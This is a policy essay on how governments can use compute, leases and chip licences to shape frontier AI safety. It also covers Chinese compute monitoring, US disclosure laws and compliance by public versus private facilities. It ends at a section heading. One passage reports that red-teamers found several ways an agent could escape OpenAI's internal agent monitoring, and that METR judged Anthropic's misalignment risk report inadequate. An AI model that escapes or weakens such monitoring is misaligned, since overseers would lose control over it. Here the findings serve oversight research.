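A government that owns computers can set conditions each time it grants access, and it can refuse the next request. EuroHPC JU does this with the EU's public supercomputers. Applicants generally have to be based in the EU or a partner country, submit their projects for review and report on the results. In its Large AI Grand Challenge, four companies shared 8 million hours of computing in 2024 on the condition that they release their models for non-commercial use or publish their findings. Those terms promoted open research in Europe, but the same terms could make safety worse if a model were dangerous, because nobody can recall weights once they are public.

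These allocations are also far too small to give the EU any leverage over a frontier developer. The run described in the last section uses 29,000 chips for 100 days, or about 70 million chip-hours, which is nearly nine times what the four winners shared.

The planned gigafactories would be big enough to matter, since 100,000 chips could finish that run in about a month. The EU's publicised conditions for them mostly concern where the hardware comes from and how much computing time public bodies will buy. A gigafactory contract could usefully add rights that the AI Act leaves weaker, such as access to a model still in training, and need not repeat the Act's duties. However, the EU still needs private investors for most of the money, so it is poorly placed to add demands that they would not face in Texas.

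Britain's main public AI machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips and would need almost a year and a half for the same run. The government offers time on its public machines to researchers and small companies. OpenAI and Google do not need this time, so threatening to withhold it would give the government no power over them. But the government can use the machines directly for safety research. In 2023 it promised priority access for its own AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models and studies how to make them safer. This research may help regulators more than any condition they could place on a small company's allocation.

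### American conditions on chips for the Gulf

The United States has used its control over the Gulf's chip supply to obtain security and investment commitments. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati AI company G42 in 2024, G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems, and the American and Emirati governments backed a binding agreement on how the two companies would secure the technology. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE agreed to align its national-security rules with American ones, to stop chips from reaching other countries, and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE.

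The Commerce Department then released the chips in batches. In November 2025 it allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. It can check what happened to one batch before approving the next.

These deals are good evidence that attaching conditions can work. Two wealthy governments and their leading AI companies accepted intrusive terms because they could not get the best chips from anyone else. But the known terms mainly protect the chips from theft and diversion to China, and bring investment to America. They do not require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Such terms can also be revoked. In its final week, the Biden administration issued a worldwide rule on chip exports that included security conditions for large foreign data centres. Two days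 before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

### A bargaining example

A worked example shows why the timing of a demand matters so much. Suppose a developer can open a 100-megawatt data centre a year sooner on federal land than on private land. Following Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, that year is worth $500 million. **All the other figures here are illustrative.**

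The government asks for testing and better security, which would cost the developer $150 million. It also asks the developer to promise to pause training for six months if evaluators find a serious danger. A pause would cost $250 million, and the developer puts the chance of one at 20%, which adds an expected $50 million. The total expected cost is therefore $200 million.

| In millions of dollars | Before construction | After construction, when a pause falls due |
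| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's cost of complying | 200 | 250 |
| Developer's loss if the government acts on its threat | 500 (no lease) | 2,000 (site closed) |
| Government's own loss if it acts | 50 | 600 |
| Value of the safety measures to the government | 400 | 400 |

Before construction, the developer accepts the package because it comes out $300 million ahead. It would accept any package that cost less than $500 million. The government can also walk away, because finding another tenant costs it only $50 million and it prefers that to hosting an unsafe site.

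Two years later the evaluators find a danger and the government asks for the pause. Pausing would cost the developer $250 million and losing the site would cost it $2 billion, so a believable threat to close the site would still work. But closing it would now cost the government $600 million in lost rent, taxes, jobs and computing for its own agencies, and the government values the pause at only $400 million. The developer can see that closing the site would leave the government $200 million worse off, so it keeps training.

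The result depends heavily on that $600 million loss, which would be larger if the state were more involved. A government that had only leased out land might lose $100 million and would carry out its threat. One that had also lent money, bought half the computing time and promised voters a lead over China would lose far more. Generous support gives a government more to bargain with at the start, but it can also make it less willing to enforce the commitments it obtained.

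Economists have described the opposite pattern in foreign investment. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), Raymond Vernon explained how a government gains bargaining power once a foreign company has sunk its money into a mine, because the company cannot take the mine home. A developer with billions of dollars of equipment on federal land is exposed in the same way, which is why closure costs it so much in the example. But Vernon's governments typically wanted a larger share of the profits, which they could take while the mine kept running, whereas a safety regulator may have to stop the activity that both sides profit from.

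If the evaluators found that the model could help someone start a pandemic, a government would probably value the pause at many times the $400 million and close the site. The threat of closure is least believable for routine breaches, such as a late report or a skipped test, because no single lapse seems serious enough to justify it. Fines or higher rent would suit those cases better, since a government can impose them without hurting itself much.

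### Staged supply and conditions in statute

A government can respond to this problem by handing over the valuable input in stages. In the example, suppose it still controls a second 100 megawatts of power, worth another $500 million to the developer. Suppose also that it would lose little by withholding that power, perhaps because it could offer it to another company. The developer would then rather pause for six months than lose the expansion.

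The Energy Department's leases already have stages. McDonald and colleagues describe three at Idaho: a development period of 6 to 18 months, a construction period of one to two years, and an operating period of ten years or more, with renewal only after a formal review. The department could make safety part of each decision to advance or renew a lease. But the longest gap between decisions comes while the models are running, and AI can change a lot in ten years. Chip licences suit this method better because developers need new chips every few years to stay competitive. Computing time suits it best because an agency can decline to renew an allocation after a few months, but no government yet supplies enough of it to matter to a frontier developer.

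Staging helps a government that wants to enforce its conditions. The conditions in Executive Order 14141 failed because the next president did not want them. If a company had signed a lease in time, its terms would have outlived the order, though the government, as landlord, could still have agreed to waive them. Similarly, in August 2025 the government converted chip-factory grants to the chipmaker Intel into an equity stake and dropped the profit-sharing and repayment terms attached to money it had already paid. Companies that take these subsidies also face a ten-year limit on expanding advanced chipmaking in China, but an agency cannot simply negotiate that limit away because the CHIPS Act of 2022 sets it.

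Congress could likewise make evaluations a condition of every federal lease for a frontier data centre. That might be easier to pass than a duty on the whole industry, because it would bind only companies that chose to use public land. But a Congress willing to legislate could also cover data centres on private land, as the three bills now before it would, and it would then hardly need the lease conditions.

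### Building elsewhere

A developer will accept conditions on a site only if they cost it less than using its next-best site would. If a private site in the example would delay the developer by only three months instead of a year, federal land would be worth about $125 million to it, and it would turn down the $200 million package. Most American developers are in something like this position, since federal sites make up a small part of the build-out. Unless officials attach the same duties to other things developers need, such as grid connections, the duties will mainly bind the companies with the fewest alternatives.

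Governments know that developers can also build abroad. In Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy's rankings, a one-year delay would drop the United States from the top group to fifth, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. If India sped up its projects by a year, it would rise from fifth to second. A government that made developers wait for a safety review before building would quickly become less attractive to them. Model evaluations need not delay construction, because developers can carry them out after the data centre opens. They would probably cost most developers much less than a year's delay.

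The United States also has some protection against companies leaving. A developer that moved from Kentucky to Abu Dhabi would still need an American licence for its chips, and Washington could attach the same safety duties to that licence. An EU agency that set strict terms for a gigafactory would have no similar leverage over a developer that left for the Gulf, though the AI Act would apply if the developer later wanted to sell its model in Europe.

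## Does a state build-out make AI development more visible, and to whom?

A state build-out gives officials a clearer view of data centres than of the models inside them. China's planners can see how busy most of the country's AI chips are, but no published document shows that the officials who vet AI models use that information. In the United States, where companies own most of the compute, company reports and outside assessors have revealed more about safety inside the leading laboratories than either the US or Chinese government has published. This information is incomplete, and much of it depends on the companies' consent.

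Planners, safety regulators, the public and rival states each see a different part of the picture.

### What China's planners can see

The main monitoring system for China's national computing network runs at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen. *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network* (Wang and Wu, 2026) reports that by June the system covered 1.37 million PFLOPS, about 72% of the country's AI computing capacity. An H100 peaks at about one PFLOPS in the number format used for these totals, so the system monitors the equivalent of roughly 1.4 million H100s, less than OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025.

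The system records in real time where the capacity is and how much of it is in use. Deng Qing, who directs the laboratory's work on the network, told Wang and Wu that schedulers need this information before they can send jobs to the right place. Demand is concentrated in eastern cities, while land and energy are cheaper in the west. An urgent job such as remote surgery has to run nearby, but model training can wait for a distant data centre with spare chips.

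American export controls make this more pressing. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains that Beijing wants to get more output from its existing chips and stop local officials from building data centres that nobody needs. The industry ministry's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) had already directed officials to monitor data centre occupancy and look harder at new projects in regions where it was below 50%.

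Planners cannot see all of the country's AI capacity. Eight hubs held over 80% of it at the end of March, yet the monitoring system covered only 72% in June, even with some regions outside the hubs included. Unless the hubs' share fell sharply in the spring, some of their capacity was unmonitored. Construction has also outpaced monitoring. *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026), a business news report from Yicai, gives the monitored total as 1.45 million PFLOPS by late August. National capacity had already reached 2.185 million PFLOPS by the end of June, so the monitored share had fallen to at most about 66%. In September, People's Daily's *超六成算力纳入监测，一体化算力网如何建？* (2026) put it at "over 60%".

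The industry ministry runs a second platform. Lin (2026), in *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测*, reports that the platform connected 10 provincial-level regions in August 2025 and now connects all 31. The ministry bases its claim to monitor computing power nationwide on this coverage, but a connected region can still have many chips that are not connected to the platform. Lin lists policy-making, industry supervision and innovation as uses for the data and does not mention AI safety.

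Some of the gaps probably concern companies that don't rent out their chips. The ministry's 2025 plan for linking data centres covers public computing resources, meaning capacity that outside customers can use (CGTN, *China unveils plan for unified computing power network*). Shanghai recruits suppliers for its city platform through an open call, and those that join must report the type and scale of their computing resources (Shanghai Data Bureau, *上海市数据局、上海市通信管理局关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知*, 2026). A company that trains models on its own cluster has less reason to join than one with spare capacity to sell.

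### Could the data reveal a frontier training run?

Official descriptions of the national system don't list everything it collects, but the port city of Xiamen has published the reporting rules for its own platform. Xiamen municipal government's *厦门市算力调度服务平台统一接口文档* (2025) requires data centres to submit:

- the make, model and speed of every AI chip;
- each customer's name, registration number and industry;
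- the computing capacity each customer uses every day, split between domestic and Nvidia chips;
- hourly readings of how hard each customer's chips, memory and network connections are working;
- each contract's value and dates, with a code for its purpose and a free-text description.

This is more than American officials routinely learn about cloud customers. The run of 10^26 operations described earlier needs 29,000 H100s for 100 days. The customer would appear on Xiamen's platform with about 29,000 PFLOPS a day, while the sample entries in the rules show 100. At full use for 100 days, that capacity could perform at most 2.5 × 10^26 operations, so an official could see that the customer was able to cross the threshold.

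The hourly readings would also give clues about whether chips are training a large model. Chips used for training tend to be busy day and night and exchange a lot of data with each other, while chips used to answer users' questions are busier when people are awake. These clues are imperfect because a long scientific simulation, or a model generating training data overnight, can look much like training.

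The platform's 13 purpose codes include transport, farming and tourism, but not model training, and it has no field for identifying the model. An operator could write "training" in the free-text description or leave it out. The rules also do not specify which number format to use when stating a chip's speed. Chips run faster in less precise formats, so totals from different data centres may not be comparable.

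An official looking for frontier training could ignore most data centres. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), by the state think tank CAICT, says that training a large base model takes a cluster of about 10,000 high-end chips, while much smaller centres can fine-tune or run one. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports that China had only 42 large AI clusters at the end of 2025.

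Chinese officials already inspect data centres for energy use. Shanghai's 2026 inspections cover computing facilities with more than 800 racks and check their electricity use against mandatory limits (Shanghai Commission of Economy and Informatization, *上海市经济信息化委关于组织开展2026年度工业节能监察工作的通知*, 2026).

No safety body is publicly known to use any of this monitoring data. The most likely candidate is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which vets AI services before release. It shares its staff with one of the offices that issued the 2023 compute plan, so it has known about the monitoring from the start and may have unannounced access to the data. The China AI Safety and Development Association is the country's counterpart to AI safety institutes elsewhere. Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls its creation a victory for Chinese experts who have long warned about catastrophic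 risks, but the association is a network of research institutions and cannot demand data from anyone.

### What the model filing system shows

The CAC learns about models mainly through a filing system that began in 2023. Before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, a company must assess the service's safety and file the results. By June 2026, 988 services had completed the process, up from 302 at the end of 2024, according to People's Daily's *China advances coordinated development of intelligent computing, advanced storage capacity* (2026).

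The regulator learns a lot from the filings about what a model will say. Under a technical standard issued in 2024, a company had to check at least 4,000 pieces of training data by hand and write at least 2,000 test questions. The questions covered 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The standard also advised developers to watch for long-term dangers outside these 31, such as self-replication or help with biological weapons.

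Under China's rules, safety includes political control. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a draft training-data standard that defined safety to include censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. China had already finalised the standard when CSET published the translation, but CSET had found no public copy of the full text.

*Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that if the state can make companies test for 31 content risks, it can also make them write safety plans and test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. The filing system shows that the state has enough authority over companies to do this. It would still need evaluators with different skills, since checking a model's answers about politics takes little knowledge of biology.

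The system also applies late in a model's development. The 2023 rules exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the Chinese public, so a developer could train a dangerous model and use it internally for months without filing anything. Compliance Week, a trade magazine, argues that China and the United States now both control AI at release, and that China just started earlier, with a standing system. The planners' data could give the CAC earlier warning, because a large training run shows up in chip use long before a company has a product to file.

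Very little of this reaches the public. The CAC publishes the names of approved services and their providers, but not the safety assessments or test results. The public mostly gets national totals for compute. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026), for instance, gives national capacity and an overall utilisation rate of 71.4%, but no breakdown by company or site.

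Outsiders learn more when Chinese companies publish their models' weights, because anyone with enough hardware can test the model for dangerous abilities. In the DigiChina forum, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute notes that China's government promotes open models but that its plan leaves companies free to keep theirs closed. This source of information therefore depends on companies' commercial choices.

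### What American companies disclose

In the United States, the main laws requiring frontier developers to disclose information are state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

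Under California's SB 53, the state government learns more than the public does. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Both kinds of report are exempt from California's public records law. Companies can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but they must describe and justify the cuts as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years.

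New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for incident reports and creates an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator. Both laws cover internal safety practices that China's filing system does not. But neither requires a developer to report where it trained a model or how many chips it used, which China's planners monitor.

Outside assessment has gone further than these laws require. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluation group, had received access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. It cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*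 (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR's reports show what this kind of access can reveal. For *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks testing the systems OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. They found several ways an agent could escape monitoring. They also found that when they started, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI says it now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

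METR also reviewed Anthropic's claim, in a public risk report, that as of July 2026 its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. METR's best guess was that the company was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and some of them led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

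A data-centre monitoring system could not have produced either finding. Pengcheng's screens can show that chips are busy, but not whether anyone is supervising the agents running on them. However, the companies invited these assessors, and a company could narrow or end the arrangement if the findings became too damaging. The government evaluators proposed in the SAFE AI Act would not need an invitation.

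### Does state involvement bring secrecy?

Governments can learn a great deal about AI without sharing any of it. For example, the tests in the voluntary testing framework from June 2026 are classified, and the White House was still withholding the framework's text in September. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reports that details of the order restricting Anthropic's Fable 5 remained classified or disputed, and that the Commerce Department took down a web page about voluntary testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft shortly after posting it.

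This probably happened because officials treated the models as a national-security matter. Public ownership was not the cause, since private companies owned the chips and the models in every case. A safety agency has good reason to keep some results secret, such as instructions for getting round a model's safeguards. But secrecy can also hide a weak test or a decision made under political pressure.

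When a government acts as a landlord or customer, it often publishes more than a private company would. Private companies often negotiate for land under nondisclosure agreements. The Energy Department put its requests for data-centre proposals and a draft lease for Oak Ridge online, and the EU has published its call for gigafactory bids. But these documents mostly describe buildings, power and money, and bidders' plans and the final terms may stay confidential.

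State involvement would also give the public access to some records through freedom-of-information law. The Freedom of Information Act lets Americans request records from federal agencies, but not from private companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI. If a developer leased a federal site, some records about the project would become available to request. The agency could still withhold classified material and confidential business information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court made the business exemption easier to use by ruling that an agency need not show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. A request might therefore reveal the rent and the construction schedule but not the model's test results.

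Classifying AI work probably makes it harder for whistleblowers to warn the public. An employee who passes classified test results to a journalist risks prosecution, however serious the danger the results reveal. The lawful alternative is to report to inspectors general or congressional committees, which can investigate but may be unable to tell the public what they find.

Private employers can silence people too. OpenAI had departing staff sign agreements under which they could lose their vested equity if they criticised the company, and dropped the practice in 2024 after the news site Vox revealed it. SB 53 now protects employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage such risks. It does not let anyone disclose classified information.

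An essay in the Cairo Review predicts that American AI laboratories will stay privately owned but take on more security clearances and classified development. It says a loss of visibility, such as officials discovering a major training run too late, could push Washington towards tighter control. Under tighter control, officials would probably see more of the most dangerous work and outsiders would see less. Assessors like METR could then need the government's permission as well as the company's.

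### Rival states, and who gains overall

China's planned network makes its data centers easier for other governments to find. Beijing announces its hubs and capacity targets, so a foreign government with satellites can concentrate on a few regions. Records like Xiamen's would help that government work out what the chips are doing, but they also show how much a city's customers depend on Nvidia. Washington could use that information to tighten its export controls, so Beijing has a strong reason to keep the records private.

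States also choose when to reveal their machines. In June 2026, China's LineShine supercomputer took first place in the TOP500, a public ranking. Guangdong High Performance Computing Society's *重磅登顶全球 TOP500！学会副理事长卢宇彤教授领衔“灵晟”超算刷新世界算力纪录* (2026) celebrated this as China's return to the top after nine years. Many outside experts say that for part of that time China had faster machines than the ones it submitted. The ranking is based on high-precision scientific arithmetic, so readers would learn little about AI training even from a full list.

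American companies reveal more to rivals because they report their spending to investors and advertise new models. Foreign governments can also read METR's reports, although the redactions apply to them as well.

| Audience | China's planned network and filing system | Private compute with disclosure laws and outside assessors | Private compute with classified government testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
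| Planner | Gains most, with live data on about two-thirds of capacity | Relies on company announcements and estimates | Gains little |
| Safety regulator | Sees content tests before release, with no known use of compute data | Gets risk summaries and incident reports | Gains early access to models, mainly for cyber risks |
| Public | Sees national totals and names of approved services | Gains most, though companies can redact | Loses, since results stay secret |
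| Rival states | See locations and totals, but not what runs there | Learn most of what the public learns | Lose, and have to guess |

A Chinese safety regulator could see much more of the country's AI development even if no new data centres were built. State planners already hold usage records for most of China's AI compute, and senior officials could order them to share those records with the CAC. An American regulator would first have to make private companies collect and hand over comparable records, probably through a new law. State direction therefore makes this kind of visibility easier to obtain, but senior officials would have to want it for safety purposes.

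## Do publicly owned facilities obey safety rules better or worse than private ones?

American records suggest that publicly owned facilities break environmental and health rules slightly more often than private ones, and that regulators fine some of them less. The gap is small, researchers disagree about how much of it is due to ownership, and most of the evidence comes from local water utilities, power plants and hospitals. A government that owned frontier data centres could more easily pay for safety than a town with ageing pipes can, but its regulator would probably find it harder to punish a violation.

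In the 1977 essay *Can the government regulate itself?*, the political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal were pessimistic about one government agency's ability to change the behaviour of another. They argued that a public agency has allies in the legislature, the courts and interest groups, so it can seek an exemption with little effort and a good chance of success. They concluded that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible", and that people who wanted more regulation might have to leave daily management in private hands.

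The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, became the standard example. It resisted two environmental laws while building the Tellico Dam, lost administrative disputes and court cases, and then won an exemption from Congress. For decades researchers had little evidence except case studies like this one. Konisky and Teodoro, in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, developed Wilson and Rachal's doubt into a theory and tested it on thousands of facilities.

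### Why a public agency might comply less

In the standard theory of regulation, a company obeys a rule when obeying costs less than the expected penalty for breaking it. Konisky and Teodoro assume that a public agency makes the same calculation but faces different costs.

Public and private utilities need the same equipment and staff to comply with a safety rule. A private utility can recover the expense from its customers, usually by applying to a price regulator. A public manager has to persuade politicians to raise water bills or taxes, and may fail. A public agency also tends to lose less by breaking the rule, because it has few competitors who could take its customers, has no shareholders who might sell, and is more likely to get a penalty overturned.

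Suppose that a rule requires equipment costing 10, and that the fine for ignoring it is 20. The figures are invented.

| | Private firm | Public agency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equipment and staff | 10 | 10 |
| Political cost of raising the money | 0 | 4 |
| **Cost of complying** | **10** | **14** |
| Chance that the regulator imposes the fine | 80% | 75% |
| Chance that the fine survives an appeal | 75% | 60% |
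| Expected fine | 12 | 9 |
| Lost customers and investors | 3 | 0 |
| **Expected cost of violating** | **15** | **9** |

The firm complies because compliance costs it 10 and a violation would cost it 15. The agency breaks the rule because compliance would cost it 14 and a violation only 9. To change the agency's decision by fines alone, the regulator would have to raise the fine from 20 to more than 31. Even that might not work, because the fine would be paid by the agency's taxpayers or customers, whom the rule protects.

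The regulator imposes a fine only if it expects to lose less by doing so than by tolerating the violation. Suppose that it loses 3 in staff time and goodwill whenever it imposes a fine, and that it fails to stop the harm if the violator wins on appeal. Its expected loss is then 3 plus a quarter of the harm if it fines the firm, 3 plus two-fifths of the harm if it fines the agency, and the whole harm if it tolerates the violation. It therefore fines a firm whenever the harm exceeds 4, but fines an agency only when the harm exceeds 5.

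Konisky and Teodoro give other reasons why regulators may hold back. Regulators may depend on the agency's services or sympathise with its managers as fellow public servants, and they can't credibly threaten to close it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), for example, could hardly put the US Navy out of business for polluting.

### What the American records show

Konisky and Teodoro used EPA records on facilities regulated under two laws. For the Clean Air Act, they followed 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned about 11% of the plants and 18% of the hospitals. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they followed 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 89% of the utilities.

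They chose these industries because public and private facilities do much the same work in them. Their statistical models also adjusted for each facility's size and past violations, for local poverty, income, unemployment and ethnic make-up, and for differences between states and years.

| Outcome | Public compared with private | Coefficient (standard error) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breaking air rules in a given year | 9% more likely | 0.14 (0.07) |
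| High-priority air violation | 20% more likely | 0.25 (0.07) |
| Health violations, water | 14% more | 0.48 (0.13) |
| Monitoring violations, water | 29% more | 0.55 (0.11) |
| Any sanction after an air violation | 1% less likely | −0.01 (0.10) |
| Fine after an air violation | 20% less likely | −0.30 (0.09) |
| Formal action after a water violation | 3% less likely | −0.25 (0.19) |

Researchers usually treat a coefficient as distinguishable from chance when it is at least about twice its standard error. All four results on violations pass that test, though the first barely does. Of the three results on enforcement, only the one on fines passes. Regulators apparently sent warnings and orders to public polluters as often as to private ones, but were less willing to fine the public ones.

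The difference in formal action between public and private water utilities could easily be due to chance, since a difference at least that large would appear about 18% of the time if ownership had no effect. Konisky and Teodoro still count it as support because their data cover nearly every facility rather than a sample. But chance also affects which utilities have a bad year, so this result is better treated as unproven.

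The absolute differences are small. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals were breaking the air rules in a typical year, and public ownership added roughly one percentage point. For an average utility in Colorado, it added 0.02 health violations a year, or one extra violation every fifty years. The 14% in the table comes from dividing 0.02 by the national average. The coefficient implies about 60% more health violations than at an otherwise identical private utility, but Colorado's average utility has so few that the increase is small.

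Ownership may not be the cause of all this. Public hospitals and utilities often serve people whom private companies would rather not serve, and the adjustments for local poverty and income probably capture only part of that difference. When Konisky and Teodoro added every other kind of large air polluter, public facilities still had more violations, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to the variety of facilities in the larger group. That is plausible, but it also means the finding is secure only for the industries they picked.

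Konisky himself warned against treating the study as a simple case for privatisation. He said in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* that selling public services can reduce accountability and lead to overspending on infrastructure. Governments could instead give public agencies more help and stronger incentives to comply.

### Water studies that point the other way

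Earlier research on water found much less difference between public and private systems. Wallsten and Kosec (2008), in *The effects of ownership and benchmark competition*, studied every community water system in the United States from 1997 to 2003 and concluded that ownership does not generally affect compliance. Systems committed fewer violations where customers and regulators could compare them with others nearby. Konisky and Teodoro reply that Wallsten and Kosec's analysis does contain several differences between public and private systems, and that the two studies broadly agree after accounting for their methods.

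*Public or Private Drinking Water?* (Kosec and Wallsten, 2005), an earlier version, helps to explain the dispute. Public systems were somewhat more likely to exceed the legal limits on contaminants, while private ones were somewhat more likely to break the rules on monitoring and reporting. Among systems serving more than 100,000 people, the results were reversed, with public systems doing better on contaminants. A frontier data centre is more like a large utility than a small one, at least in money and expertise, so this result gives some reason to expect more from large public operators.

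*Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership* (Fu, Liu and Swallow, 2020) later examined 317,587 water systems between 1988 and 2017, including those of cafes and petrol stations with their own supply. It also found that public systems broke more contaminant limits and private systems broke more monitoring rules. After adjusting for state and year, it found that public systems averaged about one more contaminant violation than private ones every 200 years of operation, and about one fewer monitoring violation every 11 years.

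Fu and colleagues suspect that some private owners skip tests on purpose. An owner who fails to send in a sample usually faces little more than an order to send it, but one whose sample is over the limit may have to replace pipes or treatment equipment. Notes in the EPA's database show that many private systems missed a required sample and never supplied it. Fu and colleagues do not conclude that public water is less safe, because private systems may have contamination that nobody measured.

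AI regulators could face the same problem, because developers carry out many of the tests on their own models. A developer with a clean record might have tested its models less thoroughly. Fu and colleagues' figures are weak evidence that public operators are more willing to report bad results. If they are, a regulator might learn more from them even while counting more violations.

These studies mostly compare water systems that have always been public with ones that have always been private. *Privatization and Quality* (Sorensen Montoya, 2024) instead followed municipal systems in four states before and after private companies bought them, and compared them with similar systems that stayed public. The sales led to about 1.4 fewer violations. An index of regulated contaminants fell by 20%, and an index of those that pose an immediate danger fell by 30%. Because the study measured contaminants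 as well as recorded violations, the whole result is less likely to be due to owners skipping tests.

This is the best evidence here that private ownership itself can improve compliance. But the average system in the sample had only 1.17 violations, so the systems that cities sold must have been on course for more violations than average. The buyers were also often larger companies with more experts. A troubled town system might have improved just as much if a large public utility had taken it over. Customers may also have paid more for the improvement, since Sorensen Montoya found that private systems generally charge more.

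### Reactors under two kinds of market

Research on American nuclear reactors compares two kinds of market regulation, so it isn't further evidence for private ownership. From the late 1990s, utilities with state-regulated prices sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent producers, which sell electricity at market prices. Most of the sellers were private companies too.

When utilities sold nuclear reactors, some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes in safety at the sold reactors with changes at those the utilities kept. The sold reactors had fewer malfunctions that forced unplanned changes in power, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. They also produced more electricity.

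Hausman thinks market prices made owners more careful. A reactor costs a lot to build but little to run, so an independent producer loses a lot of profit each day a fault keeps the reactor shut. A price-regulated utility could usually recover its costs from customers, so it had less incentive to avoid shutdowns.

The estimates were noisy because accidents are rare. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as several errors of method and data in this line of research, and the effect on emergency shutdowns became much smaller. When they left out 2008 and 2009, or used only data from before 2008, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Hausman responded to their criticisms in a short comment in the same journal. The estimated benefit is fragile because it depends on two years of data, but Lei and Tsai did not find that the sales had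 made reactors more dangerous.

Even if Hausman is right, the profit motive may protect the public less well from AI than from nuclear accidents. A faulty reactor stops earning money when it shuts down, whereas a model that can help with cyberattacks may keep earning it until somebody misuses the model, and perhaps afterwards. Hausman's explanation also depends on a strong safety regulator that can close an unsafe plant. The Commerce Department briefly acted as one in June, when its directive led Anthropic to switch off two models, but no American regulator does this routinely yet.

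How closely a regulator watches may matter as much as who owns the plant. Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen's *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* found that American reactors farther from the nuclear regulator's regional office had more safety incidents and staff with less emergency training, even though inspectors stationed at the plants checked them daily. In France, where the state-controlled company EDF runs the reactors, Bizet, Bonev and Leveque's *The effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety and compliance* found that local monitoring made plants follow the reporting rules better but had little or no direct effect on safety. Similarly, more reports from a data centre would not necessarily mean that the models there had become safer.

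### When the company outranks its regulator

China's largest state-owned enterprises resemble a national data-centre operator more closely than an American water utility does. *Central Protectionism in China* (Eaton and Kostka, 2017) documents 2,370 environmental violations by centrally owned companies between 2004 and 2016. Six power and oil companies accounted for 62% of them. The paper has no matching count for private companies, so the total cannot show that state ownership makes pollution worse. Earlier research had mostly blamed small private firms, and the paper cites one comparison that gives qualified support to the view that large state firms behave better. In coal mining, too, big state mines have had far lower death rates than small local ones.

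Their interviews with officials do show how a state company can defeat a regulator. In 2010 the heads of 54 of the roughly 120 central enterprises held the full rank of minister, so officials who wanted to discipline them were often their juniors. Officials in one district of Shanxi province tried to make two state-owned power companies save energy. They appealed unsuccessfully to the city, then to the province and finally to the parent company's headquarters in Beijing. They also worried that if they pressed too hard, the companies might cut the district's electricity.

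The managers had little reason to give way. The agency that holds the central government's shares helps decide the managers' promotions, and it mainly rewards profit, scale and market share. The environment ministry had no say in their performance reviews. Environmental officials responded by publicising violations, charging higher pollution fees, taking companies to court and passing cases to higher-ranking colleagues. Eaton and Kostka saw growing determination in these efforts but thought the underlying problem remained.

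China Mobile and China Telecom, which would run most of the planned national computing network, are also central state-owned enterprises. Local officials who objected to their security practices might have no more success than those in Shanxi did. The internet regulator, the CAC, is in a stronger position than the environment ministry was, since its staff also serve a Communist Party commission that Xi Jinping chairs. It could probably make either company obey if the Party leadership cared enough, but few lower-ranking safety agencies could.

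### From water utilities to data centres

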